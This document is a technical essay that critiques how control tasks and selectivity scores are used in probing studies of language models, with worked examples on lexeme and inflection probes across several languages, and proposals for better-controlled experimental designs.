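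The three methods are harder to compare with each other. The linear probe reads one layer, the MLP reads a mixture of layers, and the prefix changes the activations. The 21-point gap between the MLP and the linear probe on the control task therefore reflects the different representations they read as well as the different probes. Comparing the trained and random models avoids this problem because the method stays the same. But Li and colleagues trained for only one pass over the data, so part of the drop may occur because labels are slow to learn from random activations, rather than because those activations lack information about the word.

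The selectivities on the random model also contain an artefact of label frequency. The most common real tag covers 12.6% of words and the most common control label only 6.6%, so always guessing the most common label on each task gives a selectivity of 6.0 without any probing. The highest selectivity on the random model is lower than this, at 5.5 for prompting.

Arbitrary labels were easier to learn from Proj0 than from ELMo, but harder to learn from random GPT-2 than from trained GPT-2. Proj0 keeps ELMo's trained word vectors and randomises only the network above them, while random GPT-2 has random weights throughout, including its embedding table. How easily a probe learns arbitrary labels probably depends on how easily it can recover the word, and training can make that easier or harder.

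### When control accuracy barely moves

*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* has examples of the opposite pattern, in which nearly all the change in selectivity comes from the real task. The researchers probed two Pythia models, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, at 19 points in training from step 1 to step 143,000. At each point they trained linear probes on every layer for twelve properties. Control-task scores changed very little during training compared with real-task scores. For several properties, including part of speech and named-entity type, the selectivity curve is nearly the real-task curve shifted vertically.

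In such cases the subtraction hardly affects conclusions about when a property became decodable. The researchers dated that moment by the steepest rise in selectivity and compared it with the timing of a signal in the training loss. When they used the raw score instead, the order of the two events changed for only one of the twelve properties in each model.

The flat control scores are a little surprising after the GPT-2 experiment. A probe could apparently learn arbitrary labels from a model at step 1, when it has had almost no training, about as well as from the finished model. The Pythia curves summarise all layers and come from probes trained for ten passes over the data, while the linear GPT-2 probe was trained on only the last layer for a single pass. These differences in setup may explain the different results, but they also mean that a researcher can't assume in advance which of the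 two accuracies will account for changes in selectivity.

Dependency length (the distance from a word to its head) and dependency depth (the number of steps from a word to the root of the tree) had negative selectivity at every point in training, in both models. The researchers' explanation is that the real labels depend more on the sentence than the control labels do. This also fits MLP-1's slightly negative selectivity on ELMo, but the probes here were linear.

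Selectivity for both properties nevertheless rose steadily during training, so a model with negative selectivity may still be getting better at representing syntax. The researchers advise readers to interpret the timing results cautiously where selectivity is negative overall. That seems sensible for a method that subtracts a control task throughout, but it is not a reason to discard the improvement on the real labels.

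Selectivity has a different problem for five other properties, which are statistics of n-grams. The probes predict a number, and the researchers score them with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average and negative for anything worse. The control probes were tested on n-grams that were not in their training data, so their $R^2$ was negative. Selectivity subtracts the control score to discount memorisation, but subtracting a negative number made selectivity higher than the real probe's own score. For some properties it exceeded 1, the maximum score for a probe. For example, a real score of 0.86 and a control score of −0.15 would give a selectivity of 1.01.

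### One label per word or one per example

The n-gram case is one of several in which the design of the control task determines the result. The result depends on how many test items also occur in training. In ordinary prose, nearly all the word forms in the test set do, so a probe that memorises well can score very high. If no test items occur in training, the probe can only perform at chance.

Aduah and Meyer gave each word form in their African-language data one fixed random tag, so their control accuracy can vary with how easily a probe recognises each form. They found that selectivity was low in the early layers, rose steadily through the middle layers, levelled off in the deeper ones and fell slightly at the end. They take this curve to show where the models encode parts of speech. But Rizwan and colleagues found that, in other models, words are easiest to identify in the earliest layers.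 This would raise control accuracy there, and so lower selectivity, even if real accuracy were the same in every layer. We need to see the real and control accuracies separately to tell the two explanations apart. Aduah and Meyer plot the real accuracies, but they base their account of the layers on selectivity.

They also represent each word by its first subword token. Different word forms can begin with the same token, so in the early layers a probe may be unable to tell some of them apart. This would lower control accuracy for a reason unrelated to the probe's capacity.

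Selectivity can also depend on how long the control probe is trained. In *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023) trained an MLP probe to tag words from the representations of RoBERTa, a transformer model. They reported 96% on the real task and 63% on the control task, a selectivity of 33. They stopped the control probe after the same number of training steps as the real one. Arbitrary labels probably take longer to learn, so the control probe may still have been improving. If it was, longer training would have lowered the selectivity.

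Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026), in *Cosine Misleads*, studied models that answer questions about images and generate a series of internal vectors before answering. Using 191 multiple-choice questions, they trained linear probes to predict the correct letter from the state from which the model produces its answer and from the internal vector that the model feeds back into itself. For the control task, they gave each question its own random letter from A to D. They split the questions into five parts and tested each part with a probe trained on the other four.

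No question recurs, so control accuracy should be about 25% for any probe and any representation. A probe's capacity can't raise it above that level, although Zhang and colleagues write that a probe scoring higher would owe its score to its capacity. Selectivity in this design is therefore accuracy on the real task minus about 25 percentage points.

They report selectivity above 25 points at the answer state and below 10 at the fed-back vector for all five versions of their model. Given their accuracies on the real task, one control probe must have scored below 23.7% and another above 31.9%. With only 191 questions, the standard error is about three points, so the second score is rather high but still possible for a random draw.

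Always choosing the most common correct answer is a better baseline for these probes. That answer is A, which is correct for 71 of the 191 questions, so the baseline scores 37.2%, equivalent to a selectivity of about 12. Four of the five probes on the fed-back vector score below this baseline. At the answer state, the weakest probe scores 48.7%, which is 11.5 points above the baseline rather than 25. The two vectors still differ, but the comparison with random letters adds little evidence for that difference.

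### Does selectivity describe the probe and the representation together?

One could reply that selectivity was never meant to describe the probe alone. Hewitt and Liang introduce control tasks partly to show how representation and probe interact. They describe the method as measuring a probe's ability to decode a random function "from the representation of interest", and they end by stressing the "joint roles" of the two. On this view, Li and colleagues refuted a loosely worded sentence but not the measure itself.

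The reply mostly works. Differences in control accuracy came from the probes in the 2019 experiments on probe design, which kept the representation fixed, and from the representations in the comparison of ELMo's layers, which kept the probe fixed. Both uses are legitimate, but comparing selectivity becomes a problem when the probe and the representation both change. Starace and colleagues describe their selectivity of 33 as in line with probes that the literature accepts, citing Hewitt and Liang. The closest match in that paper is a linear probe on ELMo with 45 labels, whereas theirs is an MLP on RoBERTa with 17.

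Starace and colleagues also write that a probe that does equally well on the control task may be exploiting the model's architecture or the data distribution, rather than extracting useful information from the representations. But a probe can only do well on a control task like theirs by extracting word identity from the representation.

The reply does not support the stronger reading by Barez and colleagues, who take high selectivity to indicate that the representation genuinely encodes the property. They describe the control task as random labels on inputs, without specifying that every occurrence of a word must share a label. A control like the one in *Cosine Misleads* fits that description, and it would make almost any probe with high accuracy on the real task look selective. Barez and colleagues also define control accuracy as the "baseline extractability of random patterns from the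 representation", so it depends on the representation by definition.

Suppose we take a representation with high selectivity and append the vector from the start of this section, which has one position per word form. A linear probe can still recover everything it could before, because it can give the new positions zero weight. But it can now also store an arbitrary label for every word it has seen, so control accuracy rises to its ceiling and selectivity falls sharply, even though the representation encodes parts of speech as well as before. High selectivity is still some evidence that words with the same tag have something in common in a representation, since the probe learns their real tags much better than arbitrary ones. But when one layer has higher selectivity than another, the only difference may be that individual words are harder to tell apart in it.

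## Does near-zero selectivity mean that word identity is memorised?

Li and Subramani trained linear and MLP probes to predict the lexeme and the inflection of English words from the representations of 20 language models, including BERT, GPT-2 and Llama. They ran a control task for each property, and also probed some models in five other languages. Halfway through Llama-3-8B, for example, the linear probe's selectivity was 48 percentage points for inflection but only 15 for lexemes. They took the low selectivity of the lexeme probes to mean that language models rely mainly on memorisation for lexical identity. Written out in full, the inference has three steps:

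1. A probe predicts a word's lexeme hardly better than it predicts an arbitrary label attached to the word.
2. The probe therefore gets lexemes right by memorising words, and not by using anything that the forms of a lexeme have in common.
3. The language model therefore stores lexical identity word by word.

"Near zero" is a loose description of the measurements. Lexeme selectivity for the English linear probes ranges from −0.006 to 0.184, where 1 means 100 percentage points. Halfway through the network, 18 of the 20 models score above 0.11. Scores cluster around zero only at the very bottom of the network, where ten of the models score within 0.02 of zero. The bigger problems are in inferring from a low score that the probe memorises, and then inferring that the model does too.

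### From the probe's memory to the model's

Li and Subramani introduce their control tasks by asking a question about probes: whether "classifiers detect genuine linguistic structure or simply memorize training examples". By the end of the paper, they conclude that "models primarily memorize lexical relationships", but none of their experiments justifies the shift from probes to language models.

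Other researchers interpret the same result differently. Hewitt and Liang hold that a probe that does equally well on real and random labels has a large capacity to memorise. Starace and colleagues ran a control task to make sure that their probe was "not overly expressive", so equal scores would have made them distrust the probe. If Aduah and Meyer were right that selectivity isolates the linguistic knowledge in the model, a score of zero would mean that the model had contributed no such knowledge, which is close to the opposite of having memorised a vocabulary.

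We can easily get zero selectivity without a language model. Suppose we give every word form its own list of random numbers and use that list as its vector wherever the word appears. *Walk* and *walked* are then no more alike than *walk* and *teapot*, so the lexeme labels are as arbitrary with respect to the vectors as the control labels are. A linear probe with enough dimensions will learn both sets of labels by memorising thousands of words, and selectivity will be about zero.

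Li and Subramani's own results on training also fit badly with the view that the model has memorised word identity. When they probed OLMo-2 and Pythia at several points during pretraining, lexeme accuracy peaked early and then slowly declined. If it tracked how many words a model had memorised, we would expect it to rise as the model saw more text. Li and Subramani offer a better description in the abstract of the version published at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, in July 2026, where they write that transformers end up "trading off lexical identity for compact, predictive representations". This is a claim about what activations keep as the model prepares to predict the next token, and it can be true whether or not the weights store each word separately.

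Evidence that a model has memorised something has to come from the model. *Understanding or Memorizing?* (2026), a case study of German definite articles, gives an example. The researchers learned updates for specific changes of article, each tied to one combination of gender and case. These updates often affected unrelated combinations too, and the neurons that changed most overlapped substantially. The researchers conclude that the models rely at least partly on memorised associations and not strictly on rules. One can dispute whether these effects have to mean memorisation, but the argument doesn't depend on labels that a separate classifier has learned.

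### When a lexeme is just another name for a word form

Inferring from a low score that the probe is memorising has a different weakness. Predicting a lexeme is itself almost a control task, because in both tasks the label depends on the word form and the probe can succeed by identifying the form and retrieving its label.

The overlap is complete in a language where every lexeme has exactly one form. Take an invented language with four nouns, and let the control task deal out the same four labels in a random order:

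| Word form | Lexeme | Control label |
|---|---|---|
| *pim* | PIM | SUD |
| *tok* | TOK | PIM |
| *sud* | SUD | LAR |
| *lar* | LAR | TOK |

Li and Subramani's linear probe uses ridge regression, which finds its weights with a single formula:

$$W = (X^{\top}X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^{\top}Y$$

Each row of $X$ is the representation of one training word. The matching row of $Y$ has a 1 in the column for that word's label and 0 elsewhere. Each column of $W$ holds the weights for one label's score, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights.

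Switching from lexemes to control labels only shuffles the columns of $Y$. If $P$ is the matrix that does the shuffling, then

$$Y_{\text{control}} = YP \quad\Rightarrow\quad W_{\text{control}} = WP$$

The control probe computes the same scores as the lexeme probe, but in a different order. Ties aside, it is right about the control label of *tok* in a given sentence whenever the lexeme probe is right about its lexeme, so selectivity is exactly zero.

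We have assumed nothing about $X$. One model might hold each noun as an unrelated item. Another might build its nouns from shared features such as "animal" and "small", and a third might have random weights. The probe could be 95% accurate on one of them and 60% on another, but selectivity would be zero for all three. (If the researcher draws each control label independently, as Hewitt and Liang did, some words will share a label by accident and the score can move off zero. That movement comes from the draw.)

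Pimentel and colleagues raised a similar objection in 2020, pointing out that the best "probe" for a control task is a lookup table. They were writing about part-of-speech tagging, where the real task requires a choice between noun and verb for words like *love*. The lexeme task rarely requires such a choice, so a lookup table gives the right lexeme every time for most words. It fails on a few forms, such as *saw*, which can be the past tense of *see* or the noun for the tool.

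English does differ from the invented language in one systematic way. The real task gives *walk* and *walked* the same label, while the control task labels them independently. Lexeme selectivity in English therefore depends largely on whether related forms are easier to group than random ones. The data contain few related forms to group, with 11,720 forms for 7,848 lexemes, or about 1.5 each. If each form belongs to a single lexeme, at least 3,976 lexemes, just over half, must occur in only one form, so identifying the lexeme is the same as identifying the form for these words.

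If a probe assigned *walking* to the right lexeme after training on only *walk* and *walked*, that would be the clearest sign that it had found something common to all three. The English lexeme test apparently contains almost no such cases. At the bottom of Pythia-6.9B, the linear probe's accuracy is 0.980 and its selectivity is −0.002, so its control accuracy is 0.982. A probe can get the random label of a form right only by chance if that form was not in its training data, so at most about 2% of the test words can have had forms that were absent from training.

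### Chinese, Russian and Turkish

Chinese is very nearly the invented language, with 11,237 word forms and 11,184 lexemes in Li and Subramani's data. They used linear probes on four Qwen2.5 models, and lexeme accuracy ranged from 0.667 to 0.983. Selectivity stayed within about 0.003 of zero at every depth they list, because the probes were almost equally accurate on the random labels.

If this explanation is right, selectivity should be higher in languages where lexemes have more forms. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B at half its depth. The forms per lexeme and the control accuracies are calculated from Li and Subramani's tables.

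| Language | Forms per lexeme | Real accuracy (linear) | Control accuracy (linear) | Selectivity (linear) | Selectivity (MLP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.00 | 0.844 | 0.845 | −0.001 | −0.007 |
| German | 1.32 | 0.811 | 0.707 | 0.104 | 0.066 |
| English | 1.49 | 0.769 | 0.648 | 0.121 | 0.070 |
| French | 1.77 | 0.801 | 0.656 | 0.145 | 0.065 |
| Russian | 2.86 | 0.834 | 0.616 | 0.218 | 0.175 |
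| Turkish | 3.09 | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.003 | 0.128 |

The linear probe's selectivity ranks the five languages in the same order as their number of forms per lexeme, from Chinese at the bottom to Russian at the top. The order is the same for the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B and for the Goldfish models, each trained on a single language. Li and Subramani's reading would imply that Qwen2.5-7B memorised its Chinese words outright and its Russian words rather less. A much simpler explanation is that Russian has related forms to group and Chinese has hardly any. This is the pattern we would expect from the near-identity of the two tasks, although a comparison of five languages with different corpora isn't a controlled experiment.

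Turkish is an exception to this pattern. It has the most forms per lexeme of the languages compared, yet the linear probe's selectivity is only 0.003. The MLP probe on the same representations scores 0.128, second only to Russian. My best guess is that the low linear score is due to vocabulary size. The Turkish data contain only 20,881 words, against 193,320 for Russian, and a linear probe can apparently learn most of the forms individually.

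Its control accuracy is 0.875 in Turkish and 0.616 in Russian. The MLP probe compresses each representation to 64 numbers, which makes individual forms harder to memorise. Its control accuracy in Turkish is only 0.511, and the real labels have an advantage there.

Whatever the cause, the Turkish result is a problem for the inference. Both probes used the same representations, so the difference between them can't mean that the model memorised its lexemes in one case and generalised in the other. Related Turkish forms probably share something that didn't help the linear probe. If so, near-zero selectivity doesn't even show that related forms have nothing in common.

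### How much room the score has

Accuracy can't exceed 1. If $R$ is accuracy on the real task and $C$ is control accuracy, then

$$S = R - C \le 1 - C$$

A probe that predicts random labels very accurately must have low selectivity, however well the representations are organised. The linear probes on Llama-3-8B show how tightly this can limit selectivity. Depth runs from 0% at the bottom of the network to 100% at the top. The last two columns are calculated from Li and Subramani's accuracies and selectivities.

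| Task | Depth | Real accuracy | Selectivity | Control accuracy | Highest possible selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 0% | 0.912 | 0.041 | 0.871 | 0.129 |
| Lexeme | 0% | 0.864 | −0.003 | 0.867 | 0.133 |
| Inflection | 25% | 0.971 | 0.516 | 0.455 | 0.545 |
| Lexeme | 25% | 0.794 | 0.132 | 0.662 | 0.338 |
| Inflection | 50% | 0.974 | 0.482 | 0.492 | 0.508 |
| Lexeme | 50% | 0.796 | 0.146 | 0.650 | 0.350 |

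At depth 0, control accuracy is about 0.87 for both tasks, so neither selectivity could have exceeded about 0.13. Inflection's selectivity there is 0.041, which would count as memorised by the standard applied to lexemes. A quarter of the way up the model, it is 0.516. Only 0.059 of that increase comes from higher accuracy on the real labels. The other 0.416 comes from lower control accuracy, because individual words had become harder to recognise. The increase therefore does not show that Llama switched from memorising inflection to using rules. Li and colleagues had already shown with GPT-2 that control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe.

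BERT-Base has an inflection selectivity of 0.348 at depth 0, with a real accuracy of 0.934. This weakens one argument a defender could give for accepting the switch, which is that inflection is perhaps handled item by item at depth 0. Depth 0 is presumably the output of the embedding table, which holds a separate vector for each token, but BERT-Base has an embedding table too, so the argument should also apply to it.

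The width of the vectors looks like a better explanation. Inflection selectivity at depth 0 is at most 0.128 in the six models whose representations have 4,096 numbers, and at least 0.229 in those with 1,280 or fewer. Real accuracy is similar in the two groups, at 0.897 to 0.942 and 0.920 to 0.939 respectively. A wider vector gives a linear probe more weights to memorise with, which raises control accuracy and limits how high selectivity can be. The models also differ in their tokenizers and training data, so width may not fully explain the difference, but it is hard to believe that the wide models all memorise inflection and the narrow ones don't.

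The limit doesn't fully explain the difference between the tasks. In higher layers, lexeme selectivity is below the limit. At half depth, inflection selectivity reaches 95% of its highest possible score (0.482 out of 0.508), while lexeme selectivity reaches only 42% (0.146 out of 0.350).

### Eight classes against thousands

Part of that difference comes from the size of the tasks. There are eight inflectional features in the English data and 7,848 lexemes. A linear probe needs one weight for each pairing of a number in the representation with a class. For Llama, that comes to

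$$4{,}096 \times 8 = 32{,}768 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 4{,}096 \times 7{,}848 = 32{,}145{,}408$$

if the lexeme probe has a class for every lexeme.

The probe has 4,096 weights for each class. In the inflection control task, it must use them to recognise an average of about 1,465 unrelated word forms (11,720 divided by 8). In the lexeme control task, it must recognise only one or two, which is far easier.

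The Llama results bear this out. At half depth, the linear probe scores 0.650 on the lexeme control and 0.492 on the inflection control, even though a blind guess is far more likely to be right with eight labels than with thousands. The labels are random in both cases, so this difference can't reflect anything that Llama knows about lexemes or inflection. It still enters the comparison of selectivities:

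$$S_{\text{inflection}} - S_{\text{lexeme}} = (R_{\text{inflection}} - R_{\text{lexeme}}) + (C_{\text{lexeme}} - C_{\text{inflection}})$$

At half depth, the gap between the two selectivities is $0.178 + 0.158 = 0.336$, and nearly half of it comes from the control tasks. At a quarter of the depth, the gap is $0.177 + 0.207 = 0.384$, and the control tasks account for more than half.

Li and Subramani raise part of this objection in a footnote, where they call the low lexeme scores "perhaps unsurprising" because the task has thousands of classes, many of them infrequent in the training data. If the number and rarity of the classes can produce the low scores, the scores are weak evidence for any particular account of how the model stores words.

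Giving the two probes similar numbers of weights would not by itself fix the comparison. A similar calculation gives the MLP probe on Llama about 263,000 weights for inflection and 764,000 for lexemes, a ratio of about three, compared with nearly a thousand for the linear probe. Yet the MLP probe's lexeme selectivity at half depth is 0.079, lower than the linear probe's. The number of word forms in each class and the frequency of each class also matter.

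An average lexeme occurs seven times in the English data, which leaves about five occurrences for training, compared with about 4,800 for an average inflectional feature. If a lexeme is too rare for the probe to learn, the probe will usually get both its real label and its control label wrong, which pulls selectivity towards zero. For example, if selectivity is 0.30 on the words that the probe can learn, and half the test words are too rare, overall selectivity is only 0.15.

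The effect of rarity on the published scores is hard to judge. Li and Subramani's breakdowns list 3,057 test words for the English lexeme task and 9,832 for inflection, so they apparently tested the two probes on different sets of words. They may have dropped many rare lexemes, which would also explain the very high control accuracy on Pythia. In that case, the lexeme probe had fewer than 7,848 classes, and the 32 million weights are an upper limit. The two selectivities would then also describe different samples of English, another reason not to compare them directly.

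Guessing rates can also widen the gap. Singular nouns make up 36.2% of the English data, so a probe that always answers "singular" is right that often. If a researcher draws the control labels evenly from the eight features, guessing on the control task is right about 12.5% of the time. A probe that had learned nothing could then have a selectivity of 0.237. Hewitt and Liang largely avoided this problem by drawing control labels in proportion to the frequency of the real tags. Guessing helps much less on the lexeme task, because a single noun, verb or adjective presumably makes up only a small share of the data.

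### The best case for the inference

In one sense, word identity is almost certainly memorised. No general rule distinguishes *dog* from *cat*, so any system that tells thousands of words apart needs something particular to each. Li and Subramani rely on this idea when they contrast the regular ending *-ed* with lexical identity, which they call "item-specific". But the idea follows from what words are and would hold equally if lexeme selectivity were 0.5, so the probe results add little evidence for it.

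A better defence uses lexemes that have several forms. If the representations of *walk*, *walks*, *walked* and *walking* shared a component, the probe could use it to label all four, while the control task would still require it to learn four separate labels. Selectivity should then be clearly positive, provided that control accuracy is low enough to allow this and the probe can't easily learn the forms one by one. A score near zero under these conditions would be evidence that, as far as this probe can detect, related forms are no more alike than unrelated words. That evidence would still concern activations, but it would fit better with word-by-word storage than with a shared lexeme feature.

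The published scores closest to these conditions are not near zero. The linear probe on Qwen2.5-7B has a selectivity of 0.218 in Russian at half depth, with a control accuracy of 0.616. Even in English, Llama's selectivity is 0.146, so accuracy is almost 15 percentage points higher on real lexemes than on random labels. If high selectivity is a sign of generalisation, as Li and Subramani argue for inflection, these scores suggest some generalisation across the forms of a lexeme too.

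A positive score is evidence against the idea that each form has a wholly unrelated representation, but it doesn't show what the forms share. They could share meaning or only spelling, since *walks* and *walking* begin with the same four letters. A positive score therefore can't show that the model treats the forms as one word.

### A fairer comparison

A fairer experiment would use the same word forms for both tasks and sort them in two ways. Four English verbs are enough to show the design:

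| Lexeme | Base | Third person | Past | *-ing* form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WALK | *walk* | *walks* | *walked* | *walking* |
| JUMP | *jump* | *jumps* | *jumped* | *jumping* |
| CALL | *call* | *calls* | *called* | *calling* |
| OPEN | *open* | *opens* | *opened* | *opening* |

The lexeme task groups the forms by row and the inflection task groups them by column. Both have four classes of four forms, so the two probes have the same number of weights. If the researcher also collects the same number of sentences for each form, the classes are equally frequent and blind guessing is right 25% of the time in either task. One control task, which sorts the 16 forms into four random groups of four, can then serve both. Control accuracy cancels out of the comparison, so any difference in selectivity is a difference in accuracy on the real labels.

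Sixteen forms are far too few to support a conclusion, and a probe could easily memorise them. The researcher would have to repeat the experiment with many sets of verbs and many random groupings. Russian nouns, with six cases in the singular and plural, would allow larger grids, although some of their forms are identical.

The researcher could also hold out one form from each row and column, for example *walk*, *jumps*, *called* and *opening*. To get *called* right, the lexeme probe would have to connect it with *call*, *calls* and *calling*, and the inflection probe with *walked*, *jumped* and *opened*. Memorising the training forms would help neither probe. Irregular verbs would then help to separate lexemes from spelling. If a probe trained on *go*, *goes* and *going* assigns *went* to the same lexeme, it is unlikely to be relying on the letters.

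## Does high selectivity mean that the model has learned a rule?

A linear probe on a layer halfway through BERT-Base predicts the inflection of English words with an accuracy of 0.977. A probe of the same kind reaches only 0.421 when the same words are given arbitrary labels. Guessing could produce a gap of only about 0.24, well short of the observed 0.556, and word identity alone would help about equally with both sets of labels. Words with the same inflection must therefore share something in BERT's representations.

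Li and Subramani take this as a sign of general abstractions. But the shared feature could also be a few letters, or the contexts the words appear in. The control task can't separate these possibilities, because random labels are unrelated to any of them. If a researcher replaced the inflection labels with the last letter of each word, a probe might well be highly selective for those too.

### Does the probe read the suffix?

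When a word spans several subword tokens, Li and Subramani's probe receives only the last token's vector. Suppose a tokenizer splits *telephoned* into *telephon* and *ed*. At depth 0, before the model has mixed in information from other tokens, the vector for *ed* is the same for every word that ends in that token. The probe can learn "*ed* means past" as a single fact and label many words correctly. It will also do badly on the control task, because it can't tell from the vector which word it is labeling. A suffix token can therefore raise selectivity by making the real labels easier to predict and the arbitrary ones harder.

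In English, suffix tokens seem to matter little to selectivity. Li and Subramani calculate that BERT's tokenizer splits about 7% of words and GPT-2's about 42%. BERT-Base and GPT-2-Small both have representations of 768 numbers, so their probes have the same number of weights. At depth 0, inflection selectivity is 0.348 for BERT-Base and 0.347 for GPT-2-Small. If suffix tokens were the main source of selectivity, GPT-2-Small should have much higher selectivity than BERT-Base.

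Russian looks different. The table shows linear probes on Qwen2.5-7B, with control accuracy calculated from the published figures.

| Language | Depth | Lexeme accuracy | Inflection accuracy | Inflection control accuracy | Inflection selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0% | 0.916 | 0.915 | 0.856 | 0.059 |
| English | 25% | 0.952 | 0.977 | 0.594 | 0.383 |
| Russian | 0% | 0.315 | 0.850 | 0.333 | 0.517 |
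| Russian | 25% | 0.960 | 0.977 | 0.473 | 0.504 |

At depth 0 in Russian, the probe finds the right inflection for 85% of the words but the right lexeme for fewer than a third. The probe is able to learn that many lexemes, since its lexeme accuracy is 96.0% a quarter of the way up, but the vectors at depth 0 don't identify them. This is probably because Qwen's tokenizer splits many Russian words, and the last piece is often little more than an ending.

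Selectivity at depth 0 is 0.517 for Russian and 0.059 for English, but the same embedding table is unlikely to hold an abstraction for Russian inflection and a memorised list for English. The Russian data also contain about five times as many word forms, which makes arbitrary labels harder to learn, so tokenization may explain only part of the difference. Repeating the experiment on single-token words would help show how much it explains.

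Using only single-token words would not remove all information about spelling. *Walked* and *jumped* have separate rows in the embedding table, but a model may still learn from its training text that both end in *-ed*. A direct check is to measure how well the letters alone predict the labels.

Dankers, Langedijk and colleagues (2021), in *Generalising to German Plural Noun Classes*, included such a check. They trained small recurrent networks to form German plurals, then trained probes to predict from a network's internal state which plural ending it would choose. For comparison, they made a table of the most common ending for each combination of a noun's gender and last two letters. The table used no information from the network's internal state, yet its predictions scored 82.0 out of 100, 41 points above their probes' highest score on a control task. Researchers who compared a probe only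 with random labels could easily conclude that the network represented an abstract category when the probe was relying on gender and two letters.

### Does the probe read the neighbouring words?

The surrounding words often indicate a word's tense or number. For example, *yesterday* suggests a past-tense verb and *these* suggests a plural noun. After the first layer, a word's representation can include information from such context words. Li and Subramani cite a 2024 study by Acs and colleagues, which found that in two multilingual models the words before a target reveal more about its inflection than the words after it.

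At depth 0, the model hasn't yet combined the words of the sentence, but a probe on BERT-Base already reaches an accuracy of 0.934. The probe can therefore get most labels right without context, although this doesn't show what it relies on in higher layers.

Context probably helps with the remaining words. The probe's error rate falls from 6.6% at depth 0 to 2.3% in the middle of BERT-Base. At depth 0, *put* has the same vector in "They put it away yesterday" and "They put it away every night", so the probe has to give both the same label. At higher layers the two vectors differ, so the probe can label them differently.

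The ending *-s* raises a similar problem, since *walks* can be a plural noun or a third-person verb. Averaged over all layers, linear probes label 96.0% of third-person verbs correctly on BERT-Base and 82.8% on GPT-2-Small. For plural nouns, the figures are 98.3% and 97.4%. The lower accuracy on GPT-2's verbs may be partly because GPT-2 reads only the words before the target, while BERT reads those on both sides. Other factors must contribute, because OLMo-2 also reads only the preceding words and its probes label 93.8% of third-person verbs correctly.

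Context is legitimate evidence, and a model that uses *yesterday* to identify *put* as past has represented something about tense. But this is information about the sentence, and it doesn't show that the model has learned how English marks tense on verbs.

### Which words would separate the explanations?

Testing on some kinds of words removes one source of help but leaves others. The probe's training data must not include any form of the test words, because the probe could otherwise have learned the answer for each word.

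| Test words | What success would rule out | What could still explain success |
|---|---|---|
| Single-token regular forms, such as *walked* | The probe needs a separate suffix token | Spelling that the model has learned, or context |
| Irregular forms, such as *went* and *mice* | The probe needs the regular suffix | Context |
| Look-alikes, such as *bed* and *lens* | The probe treats every final *-ed* or *-s* as a suffix | Context |
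| Ambiguous forms, such as *put* and *read*, in both uses | The probe relies on the form alone | Context |

Context appears in every row, so the most informative version of the test uses irregular words at depth 0 or with no sentence around them. If a probe trained on regular plurals recognises *mice* under these conditions, then *mice* shares something with *cars* and *houses* other than a final *-s* or a neighbouring word, which would be good evidence for an abstract plural category.

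High selectivity on a probe for plural nouns would not be evidence that the model has learned a rule for producing plurals, because the model could group existing forms into a category without one. For example, no general rule of English turns *mouse* into *mice*, so the model must have learned that form individually, even if it represents *mice* and *cars* as members of the same category.

Li and Subramani break accuracy down by inflectional feature and part of speech, a breakdown that mixes regular and irregular words. They also note that they did not explicitly examine forms with more than one grammatical function.

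### Testing on lexemes that the probe has never seen

In Li and Subramani's random split, most test words have forms that also occur in training. A lexeme-disjoint split is much stricter:

1. The researcher assigns each lexeme, with all its forms, to either the training set or the test set.
2. The probe trains on sentences containing the training lexemes, such as *walk*, *walks* and *walked*.
3. It then has to label forms of the other lexemes, such as *jumped*, without having seen *jump* in any form.
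4. The researcher also tests the same probe on new sentences with the training lexemes, to measure how much familiarity helped.

It is important to use the same probe in the last step, because a new probe trained on fewer lexemes could exaggerate memorisation. Research on morphological inflection, a related task, shows a similar effect. In this task, a network receives a lexeme and a set of features and has to produce the form, for example *walked* from *walk* and "past". Goldman and colleagues (2022) compared networks trained on two different splits and reported that accuracy fell by 30% on average when the test lexemes were new. Payne and Kodner (2025), in *Lemmas Matter, But Not Like That*, trained each network once and tested it on familiar and new lexemes together. Across 36 languages and three kinds of network, accuracy was 92.2% on familiar lexemes and 80.9% on new ones, a drop of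 only 11 points. They traced much of the discrepancy between the two studies to the earlier study's stricter split, which had also removed nearly 30% of the lexemes from training.

A control task adds little in this design, because the probe can do no better than chance on the random labels of unseen words. A baseline that is given only the last few letters of each word would be more useful, because an unseen word like *jumped* still ends in *-ed*, and the split doesn't remove that cue.

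Lexemes can also overlap. A probe trained on *underwent* may recognise *went*, although dictionaries list *undergo* and *go* separately. *Frequency matters* (Kakolu Ramarao, Tang and Baer-Henney, 2025) mentions this problem in its own lexeme-disjoint Spanish data, where some verbs differ only by a prefix.

### What invented words add

Neither the model nor the probe can have memorized the inflection of an invented word. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, applied this idea to probing. They replaced words in the test sentences of an English treebank with pseudowords of the same grammatical kind. They took the pseudowords from a database of plausible English non-words and added regular endings by rule. They named the results Jabberwocky sentences, after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem.

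Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) trained two kinds of probe to recover which words in a sentence are grammatically linked, using BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa's representations of ordinary sentences. They then tested the probes on both ordinary sentences and Jabberwocky versions, in which nonsense words replace the content words. Since the two test sets had the same grammatical structure, a probe that relied only on syntax should have done equally well on both.

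Every score fell. The share of links that one probe identified correctly dropped by 15.4 percentage points on average, though with BERT it still beat the best baseline by 20.4 points. The other probe predicts how far apart two words are in the tree and is scored by the correlation between predicted and true distances. BERT's lead over a baseline that ignores the words shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, just below the 0.584 from linking each word to the next.

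Hall Maudslay and Cotterell conclude that the probes had been using clues from word meaning. They don't conclude that the models lack syntax, because the problem may be that the probes had never trained on Jabberwocky sentences. They would have preferred to train the probes on these sentences as well, but didn't have enough pseudowords.

The same design needs changes before it can test inflection, because its pseudowords keep the regular endings. A probe could still label an invented verb such as *blicked* from its last two letters. Tokenizers also tend to split unfamiliar words, which makes the last token more likely to be the bare suffix. To separate the effects of spelling and context, a researcher would have to test *blicked* on its own, and then an invented verb with no ending in a sentence clearly about the past. Success on the first test would point to spelling, and success on the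 second would point to context.

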